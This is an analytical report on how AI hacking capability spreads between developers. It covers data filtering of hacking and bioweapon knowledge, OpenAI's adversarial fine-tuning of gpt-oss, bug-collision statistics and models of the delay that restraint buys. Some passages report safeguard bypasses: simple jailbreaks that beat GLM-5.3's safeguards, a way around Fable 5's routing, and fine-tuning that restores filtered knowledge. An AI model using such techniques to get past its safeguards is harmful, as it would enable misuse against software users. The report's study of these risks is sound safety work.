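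| Kimi k1.5, after o1 | 4 months | Existence proof and the same hint | Probably similar, with less evidence |
| GPT-5.5, after Mythos Preview | 16 days | Probably nothing from the model itself | High, but only a partial match |
| GLM-5.3, after Mythos Preview | 4 months | Existence proof and possibly outputs from other models | Mixed |

GPT-5.5 is still the best evidence that a second developer would reach similar hacking skill without copying the first. OpenAI had only 16 days to copy Mythos Preview, and no ordinary way to distil it because Anthropic had never offered it to the public. R1-Zero is better documented, because DeepSeek published its method and other laboratories got it to work. But it is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because it followed a success that everyone in the field knew about.

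Even so, two closed American companies reaching the same level is imperfect evidence that they got there independently. OpenAI and Anthropic share a history and can study each other's earlier models. Like DeepSeek, they also train on web data that includes text written by their rivals' models. These links could have led both companies towards the same result long before either had a model that could hack well. If Google later matched Mythos Preview, that would be even weaker evidence, because Anthropic had given Google access to the model as a launch partner.

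OpenAI could remove some of the doubt by publishing the date when GPT-5.5 first reached its hacking scores in training. If that was before 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, news of its success could not have prompted OpenAI's work. The date would not rule out earlier influence through shared staff and research.

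## Can a developer build a strong model without the dangerous skill?

A developer that doesn't want its model to hack could try to leave the skill out. If it can do so without weakening the model much in other ways, the skill will spread only as far as developers choose to include it. If hacking comes with any model that codes well, general progress will bring it to every developer. The usual method for leaving a skill out is data filtering, which means removing material that would teach it from the training data. So far, filtering has worked better for biology than for hacking.

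### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. As this training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but a developer that includes security tasks in training is already some way towards doing so.

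Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with that material, using its own test of recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build a working exploit with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

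| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks, although 42 or 63 would fit too. With 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance, whereas the rise from 7 to 17 is much too large for that. Most of the improvement over Kimi K3 therefore remained after the removal, either because the model had learned to hack from general coding practice or because the filter missed a lot of relevant material.

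Allowing three attempts hides some of the loss. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54 to 43 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for Kimi K3.

The result also doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered everything from the beginning, because K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Moonshot designed and ran the test, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported at the time that nobody had independently verified the results.

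The 81 per cent is also hard to compare with other models' scores on other tests. Kimi K3 built working exploits for a third of Moonshot's tasks but never reached the top tier of ExploitBench in the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. Moonshot's test is probably easier, so its results don't show that K3.1 Pro had overtaken Mythos Preview.

K3.1 Pro remained strong at programming. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. But Maier gives no coding scores for the unfiltered version, so it's impossible to tell how much the removal weakened the model's coding.

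Kimi K3 looked like a strong general model without the dangerous skill, although The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that it was also far behind in mathematics. Three months later, after a lot of post-training, its unfiltered successor solved nearly three times as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks. So a developer whose model lacks the skill may just not have reached it yet.

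Still, strong coding skills don't always come with strong hacking skills. In a comparison by NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, Anthropic's older Opus 4 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 at repairing software (66.7 per cent against 63.0). It scored far lower on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (46.9 per cent against 73.5), and about the same on CVE-Bench, another hacking test. So models with similar coding ability can differ a lot on one kind of hacking test, but that doesn't mean a developer could produce that difference deliberately.

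### Keeping a model ignorant of biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that filtering can work. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text and the others on versions without material related to biological weapons.

The filter works in two stages. A simple program first checks each document against a list of terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small language model then checks the rest and discards those it classifies as too close to the dangerous subjects. Because the second stage handles so few documents, filtering takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used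 for training. The team's strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document.

The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original questions right, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model judges each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense were not noticeably worse.

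The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or training the finished models further on a smaller set of material. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biological text, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid the main method of suppression but had no effect on the filtered models. This makes sense if suppression only hides the knowledge, while filtering prevents the model from learning it.

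The whole 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were weak even for their size, and a multiple-choice test can't measure whether someone could use the knowledge in a laboratory.

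Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have also filtered their training data. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the data for Evo 2, its DNA model. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences from the data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. These models have few other ways to learn about viruses, so leaving out the sequences should create a real gap. But many virus genomes are in public databases, and anyone with a model's weights can train it on those genomes.

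### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI ran roughly the opposite experiment before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model but could spend millions of dollars training it further. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, they first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

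The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It still scored lower than OpenAI's closed o3 model on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and one point higher on the fourth. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

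The version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues gave harmful training was usually the best of the open-weight models they compared, though often by little or nothing. For example, it was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at spotting errors in laboratory procedures. They did not give the other models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could have done with them. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not greatly advance what the best models could do.

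The team trained the hacking version on 264 challenges, but its gain on a harder, professional set was within the margin of error. Without hints from the team, it also failed on every simulated network. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of cases and found something useful in only 4 per cent.

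Before any of this training, OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. Halving the data is much weaker than removing it, because a model can still learn a fact from the copies that remain. The two models also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against O'Brien and colleagues. It does suggest that partial filtering may achieve very little.

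### Knowledge and general skill

Other researchers have filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but can't reliably remove a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, because a model doesn't need any particular fact to behave that way.

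Hacking belongs partly to both groups. It requires some specific facts about the software under attack, but much of the work is the same as debugging, which every coding model is trained to do. If the proposed distinction extends to skills, a filter could remove some of the facts and leave most of the ability, which is roughly what happened with K3.1 Pro.

The gpt-oss results suggest the same thing. Extra information and fewer refusals helped the model a lot in biology, but poor general ability held it back in hacking. By late 2026 the best models had much more general ability, so security material might now help them more than it helped gpt-oss. This could explain Moonshot's result, if the gap between its two versions was more than chance.

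A model can also learn a skill without reading about it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. One such technique, reinforcement learning, rewards whatever works, so a model can learn through practice what a filter removed from its training text. Moonshot tried to address this by removing security exercises as well as text. It could hardly remove ordinary coding exercises, because its customers pay for a model that can program.

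Biology, too, requires reasoning as well as facts. Even after special training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Better general reasoning might help a model do this, regardless of what the filter removed.

### Getting around a filter

Someone with a filtered model can give it the missing facts. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could see the relevant summary. If the missing facts are easy to find, the model may add little, since a person could look them up without it. This will become less reassuring as models get better at finding and combining scattered results.

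A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects. It stopped the models from using the summaries well, and it worked well alongside filtering. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and showed it the summaries.

This weakness can be useful for closed models. A developer could filter its main model's training data and let only trusted customers, such as virologists, connect the model to a database of the missing material. Other users would have a model that contained much less of this information.

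Fine-tuning is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for biology. Public records of software flaws and their fixes are plentiful, and exploits are easy to check, so an attacker relies less on expensive experts. A model's size gives some protection. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien's models, so retraining it would take far more than two chips. That would stop most individuals, but not a government or a large company.

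Stronger models might also work out the missing facts themselves. O'Brien's models were too weak to test this. Some biological facts are hard for a model to deduce because they come from experiments whose outcomes nobody could have predicted. Wallace and colleagues likewise suspect that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world rather than on reasoning. But in software a model can often run the experiment itself, so missing knowledge is much less of an obstacle.

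### Who would leave the skill out

A general AI company gives up little by leaving out dangerous biology, because few of its customers need that material. Companies also have reason to worry about misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Coding is a main source of income for AI developers, and security work is becoming a product too. Microsoft has built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* presents as Microsoft's answer to the big security models. Defenders need much of the same ability as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that are rarely examined.

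Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that the skills that make models commercially valuable also seem to make them dangerous, and that competition discourages any single developer from holding back. Moonshot's policy requires little restraint. The company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the level of cyber capability Moonshot is willing to release rises whenever the leading closed models improve.

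One developer's filter also does not restrict other developers. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test. An attacker choosing between the two companies' models would therefore lose 4.8 points rather than 9.5 because of Moonshot's decision. If DeepSeek's next model scores above 90.5, the attacker will lose nothing.

A law could bind several developers at once. The Indian Express reported that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. Such rules would be fairly easy to apply to a product sold for hacking, but much harder to apply to a general coding model that gained the same skill as a side effect.

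## Do different people and models find the same software flaws?

Two models can be equally good at hacking and still find different flaws. Whether others find the same flaw matters to anyone keeping it secret, because the secret is much less useful once someone else discovers it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. A bug collision is the independent discovery of a flaw that another party already knows about.

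Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret so they can use them to break into computers. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's developer. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that keeping a flaw secret is riskier if other people are likely to find it, since they could use it against Americans.

The chance that two teams find the same flaw depends on how many flaws there are as well as on who is looking. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find, and two equally skilled teams each find 20 of them at random. On average, they will have 4 in common. If the program had 25 flaws and each team still found 20, they would have an average of 16 in common.

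### Heartbleed and the two estimates of 2017

The best-known case of independent discovery is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for more than two years. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, which a single case can't show.

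In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart analysed a secret stock of exploits from a private research group, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers. According to Ablon's slides on the study, the data covered 207 exploits and the flaws behind them, from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart split the period into intervals and counted the share of the flaws that other people had found and made public by the end of each one, removing those flaws before the next count. The median share was 5.7 per cent for one-year intervals and 0.87 per cent for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40 per cent.

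Herr and his co-authors, at Harvard, instead used public records to count the serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL that at least two different parties had reported. Their first version, in July 2017, put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year, based on more than 4,300 flaws, as Naked Security reported. That was too high, because some of the "duplicates" in Chrome's database were repeat reports from one person or came from Google's automatic testing system finding the same flaw twice. In the corrected version, from October, 340 of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7 per cent, had been reported by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox, 21.9 for Android and 3.5 for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL sample had only 57 flaws.

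Much of the difference between the studies comes from the kind of flaw. A skilled group chose the RAND flaws for use in attacks, whereas the public records include many that are easier to find. The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a collision only when the flaw became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of secrecy worry more about a rival agency finding the same flaw and also keeping it secret, which RAND's data could not capture. The Harvard team counted any two finders, including a software company and an outsider.

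The Harvard figures capture few rediscoveries made after a fix is out, because hardly anyone reports the flaw again by then. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, perhaps because people find easy flaws quickly, or perhaps because fixes arrived and people stopped reporting. Nobody fixes a flaw that its finder keeps secret, so its chance of rediscovery over a year could be higher than the rate in the public records.

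Poor record-keeping can also hide collisions. Heartbleed doesn't appear among the Harvard duplicates because OpenSSL credits only Mehta in its records. Other errors can make collisions look more common than they are. Some people report one flaw under several names to collect more than one reward, and others search a product because a colleague has just found flaws there, so their discoveries aren't quite independent.

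### How long a secret stock lasts

If other people find a constant share r of a secret stock each year, the share still unknown to them after t years is

S = (1 − r)^t

| Yearly rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| 12.7% (Harvard, all four programs) | 87% | 76% | 51% |
| 21.9% (Harvard, Android) | 78% | 61% | 29% |

An agency with 100 zero-days would still have 75 to itself after five years at the lowest rate, and 29 at the highest.

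RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year looks low beside its own figures on how long flaws last. Ablon gives an average life of 6.9 years before a flaw becomes public. If the risk is constant, about 13 per cent of the stock would become public each year, leaving 48 per cent after five years. The way RAND calculated its rate probably explains some of the gap. The rate is a median, so an unusually bad year has little effect on it, and others have had little time to rediscover flaws found late in an interval. The average life may also reflect flaws that became public in other ways, such as the group itself giving them away. Still, the two studies seem to disagree less than their headline rates suggest.

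A constant rate is only an approximation, since people should find the easiest flaws first. In the RAND data, a quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half. At that rate, three quarters would have become public in a little over seven years, but it took nine and a half. Ablon found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret, though the sample may have been too small to find one. An agency that keeps flaws secret therefore has little basis for guessing which ones will stay secret longest.

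Ablon gives two possible explanations for long lives and low collision rates, and lists both as arguments for keeping flaws secret. Flaws may be so hard to find that other people are unlikely to find the same one. Or they may be so numerous that telling the developer about one adds only modest protection. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome and Firefox, found that discovering and fixing flaws clearly made it harder for attackers to find any. Those two browsers therefore probably don't have too many flaws for repairs to help.

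### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several people tested whether other models could find the same flaws. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported the most widely quoted result, that all eight models tested detected the flaw Anthropic had featured in the FreeBSD operating system. One of those models used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A small open model also worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

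But AISLE had shown the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that they received the relevant code, a description of the flaw and hints about its type. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* wrote that the models recognised the flaw in 18 out of 18 cases but also raised a false alarm in 12 out of 18.

A false-alarm rate like that hardly matters when someone has already picked out the faulty code, but it ruins a search. If one of a program's 1,000 pieces of code is faulty, a model that always catches the fault but wrongly flags two-thirds of the other pieces would raise 667 alarms, of which one would be right.

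Mythos Preview's false-positive rate is uncertain. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic hadn't said how often the model flagged sound code. Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed with its severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but that figure excludes any cases the company had already filtered out.

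AISLE then built a program that scans a whole codebase without anyone choosing the code first. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, small models again detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, and the scans found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is better evidence than the first test, but AISLE already knew which flaw it hoped to find, and it sells a system that competes with Mythos.

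An independent programmer ran a smaller but fairer test, published as *Will It Mythos?* (2026) on the blog *I've done some things*. It used nine flaws that Mythos had found, all believed to be too recent for the models to have seen in training. The programmer told each model which file to examine but not what to look for, and gave it one attempt per flaw. The best models, including GPT-5.5 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4, found four of the nine, although Gemma had some extra attempts because its software kept crashing. Several models could identify all nine when the programmer pointed them directly at each flaw.

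With only nine flaws, the best models' true success rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 79 per cent. The test may also have been too easy, because the programmer kept only flaws that Anthropic's Opus could recognise when shown them. The programmer argues that naming the file is no real hint, since auditors check every file anyway. That's fair for finding the flaw, but checking every file also gives a model many more chances to raise false alarms.

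Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, ran a similar test on 15 flaws that other companies' AI systems had found in Fider, a web application for collecting customer feedback. They ran the models in search software from their own company, Hacktron. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 each found 11 of the flaws, and the four open-weight models found between 3 and 8. One of the most serious flaws was found by only two of the eight models. GPT-5.5 found only 7 flaws when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software instead. Two people using the same model may therefore find different flaws if they set it up differently.

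At least once, two AI systems have also found the same flaw outside a test. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, reports that when OpenSSL's maintainers published fixes in April 2026, they credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one. Anthropic's was among AISLE's five, and AISLE had reported it 63 days earlier. In FreeBSD that spring, each company was credited with three flaws, none of them shared. However, AISLE started searching after Anthropic's best-known find had been fixed, so it could hardly have reported that one. Fort founded AISLE and chose the comparisons, but the credits are public, and they suggest that two capable systems can search the same software and find mostly different flaws.

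### Duplicate reports in 2026

Linux maintainers, by contrast, have seen different groups find the same flaws at nearly the same time. When someone privately reports a flaw, maintainers often place it under embargo, which means that everyone involved keeps quiet until a fix is ready. In April 2026 an engineer, Clemens Lang, wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), agreed, writing in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it took to finish a fix.

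In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. He attributed this to "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because such flaws turn up with several researchers at once, "often on the same day". It also asks the finder not to publish code that triggers the flaw.

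If different people often find the same flaw on the same day, RAND's rediscovery rate of 0.87 per cent in 90 days is badly out of date for flaws of this kind. But the maintainers gave no totals, so we can't calculate a rate from their accounts. Duplicates also stand out to them, and they never hear about a flaw that one person has found and kept secret.

More people searching would produce more duplicate discoveries even if their tools had nothing in common, and similar tools add to the effect. Suppose ten people search a program, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding any particular flaw. If their chances are independent, a flaw found by one of them has a 61 per cent chance of being found by at least one of the other nine. If all ten use a model that always finds the same tenth of the flaws, that chance is 100 per cent. But together they would find only 10 per cent of the flaws, compared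 with about 65 per cent for the independent searchers. Flaws that similar models can find are therefore much less likely to stay secret, while more of the other flaws remain unfound.

Real searches fall somewhere between these extremes. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so they probably miss many of the same flaws. But even the same model's results vary from run to run. Anthropic found its most serious OpenBSD flaw during a thousand runs of Mythos Preview that together cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A rival with the same model and a smaller budget might well have missed the flaw.

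How often different searchers find the same flaw also depends on the software. Schneier and Lie expect models to do best on code that resembles their training data, such as Linux and the major browsers, and worse on industrial control systems or medical devices. Fewer people also have access to that software to search it. A collision rate measured on the Linux kernel could therefore be far higher than the rate for hospital equipment.

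Some apparent collisions have nothing to do with AI. In May 2026 a developer published a serious Linux flaw and accidentally broke the embargo on a closely related set of flaws called Dirty Frag. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that the developer didn't use AI and spotted the problem in a public code change. Repairing a flaw can reveal it to others, so counting every duplicate report as an independent discovery would be wrong.

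The yearly rates from 2017 may also poorly describe collisions between AI searches. When a better model comes out, everyone with access can search old code again, and many will do so in the same few weeks. Collisions would then come in bursts after each release. Several new searchers could find a flaw within days, even if it had stayed secret for years, so the time it had already stayed secret would be a poor guide to how much longer it would remain so.

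## How much time does one developer's restraint buy?

If rivals will soon have similar models, and those models will find many of the same flaws, a developer may conclude that holding back is pointless. "If we don't build it, someone else will" is a common defence of building something dangerous. As a full argument, it needs four premises:

1. If one developer doesn't build the capability, another will.
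2. The other developer will get there so soon that the delay is worth little.
3. The other developer will handle the capability no more carefully.
4. Holding back won't slow the others down.

If all four are true, a developer that holds back loses sales and influence, and the world gains nothing.

Someone else would probably have built the hacking capability, since OpenAI and Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview within five months. But people sometimes claim that a rival would do the same thing without checking whether it could. The policy researcher Helen Toner gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Companies that wanted to sell huge numbers of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates argued that China would otherwise make the same offer. The interviewer pointed out that China couldn't make the chips.

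The next developer may also be less careful. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, was glad that Anthropic was the first to build such a model, and doubted that some other companies and governments would have given up the chance to use it for themselves.

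This is a reason to develop the capability first, but not to sell it. Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all believe it, they will race to be first.

### The average wait for the next developer

Suppose a developer is about to reach a capability and stops. It has n rivals working independently, and each has the same small chance λ of getting there in any month. The chance that none of them has arrived after t months is

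P(nobody yet) = e^(−nλt)

and the average wait for the first of them is 1/(nλ). If each rival would take 24 months on average by itself, λ is 1/24. With five rivals, the average wait is 4.8 months, and with three it is 8 months. These waits are much shorter than 24 months because they end as soon as the luckiest rival arrives.

The actual wait could be much shorter or longer than the average. With five rivals, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one reaches the capability within two months and an 8 per cent chance that none does within a year.

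A developer that drops out early delays a dangerous capability much less than one that stops at the last moment, because it might not have been first anyway. If six equally good developers start together, the first will reach the capability after an average of 4 months. If one drops out at the start, the average rises to 4.8 months, a delay of about three and a half weeks.

### Why a short lag can hide a long delay

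Real rivals depend on the same chips and published research, so they tend to reach a capability at around the same time. Suppose there is an even chance that everything they need is already in place. If it is, each rival would take an average of 6 months alone, and if not, 42 months. The average wait for the first of five rivals is still 4.8 months, but the chance that one succeeds within two months rises from 34 to 51 per cent. The chance that none succeeds within a year also rises, from 8 to 12 per cent.

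An early success by the leader suggests that one developer's restraint won't delay the capability for long, because it makes it more likely that the rivals had everything in place too. If the leader had the same odds as they did and succeeded almost immediately, the chance that everything was in place rises from one in two to seven in eight, and the average wait falls to 2.1 months.

Announcements and copying have a different effect because they depend on the leader. If news of the leader's success doubles the speed of all five rivals, the observed lag before the next one succeeds will average 2.4 months, although without the leader the wait would have averaged 4.8 months.

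The difference can be larger if some rivals copy. Suppose two of the five work independently and average 24 months each. The other three average 6 months when they can learn from the leader, but 36 months when they can't. If the leader builds the model, the first rival matches it after an average of 1.7 months. If the leader never builds it, the first rival takes an average of 6 months. The observed lag would be less than a third of the delay caused by the leader's restraint. The actual size of this effect depends on how much followers gain from distillation and other copying, which outsiders can't measure well.

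The lag between two developers' models can also be longer than the delay that one developer's restraint would have caused. GLM-5.3 came out more than four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but if Anthropic had built nothing, Z.ai could still have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.3 might have been delayed by only a few weeks. Rivals may also have unreleased models that nobody outside has measured.

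### Not building, not releasing and not announcing

If a developer doesn't build a model, rivals can't steal it, distil it or be encouraged by it. Defenders also lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

A developer that builds a model but doesn't release it can still let defenders use it. Rivals can't easily distil a model they can't query, but they may still steal the weights, and knowing the model exists will encourage them. The developer can also keep using the model for its own research. Mowshowitz considers Mythos a large step towards automating AI research, so withholding such a model from customers may not slow its developer at all.

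Keeping the model's existence secret would avoid encouraging rivals, but this is hard to do while repairing the world's software. According to Mowshowitz, an outside observer had worked out by 2 April, five days before Anthropic's announcement, that the company had a system searching open-source code for flaws. Secrecy also leaves everyone outside the chosen group unprepared.

Developers can also withhold a model temporarily. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai gave its model to vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic continued to require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models. Two weeks is enough time to test a model but hardly enough to repair much software.

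### What the time is for

A delay is useful only if people use the time it gives them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend also reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to prepare for a dangerous AI capability an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available. During that time, governments and companies can train the people who run power grids, build new defensive tools and plan how to recover from attacks.

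Toner thinks governments can realistically keep track of the most advanced models, because training one takes an enormous number of chips. Preventing the spread of a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is much harder, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

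Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising the danger earlier, even if no developer holds back. Toner favours both, but warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very fast or several dangers arrive together. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that try to take over on their own.

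Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the buffer closes and why the leaders can stay ahead anyway. In their model, performance p depends on how much a developer spends on computing, i:

p = f(i)

Better chips and methods raise f over time. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same spending also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

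Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train at first and the cost halves every nine months. A company with $12.5 million could afford it after 27 months. By then, a leader still spending $100 million could do training that would have cost $800 million at the start. In practice, leaders have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

On this model, the biggest developers usually encounter dangerous capabilities first and can use their better AI to defend people against the weaker AI that follows. But their advantage shrinks if extra performance eventually stops being useful. In some fields, possibly including biology, attack may also be so much easier than defence that better AI can't make up for it.

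The basic model assumes that every developer benefits equally from new methods. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption because leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret. A leader that does so can slow the fall in its followers' costs, but it can't stop others from finding the same savings.

### Project Glasswing's head start

Mowshowitz noted that when Anthropic began giving defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, maintainers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and fixing flaws. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the best tools, but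 the enlarged project had about 200 members.

Anthropic did not keep the underlying model from the public for long. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which used the same base model but sent risky requests to an older one, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Three days later, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards. The government then imposed export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos. By October, Anthropic was offering a newer Mythos model to approved security professionals and moving Glasswing's members into that programme.

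On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues forecast 6 to 12 months, which meant a date between late November 2026 and late May 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, about three months after the forecast. GLM-5.3 succeeded almost as often as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so the forecast was too long for writing exploits.

Other measures put the match a little later or leave it uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was about as good at hacking as the top closed models of around April, and GLM-5.3 still trailed on long attacks. In June Anthropic had predicted that "many other AI companies" would have such models within 6 to 12 months, but it isn't clear that many do. The gap in general ability is small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December.

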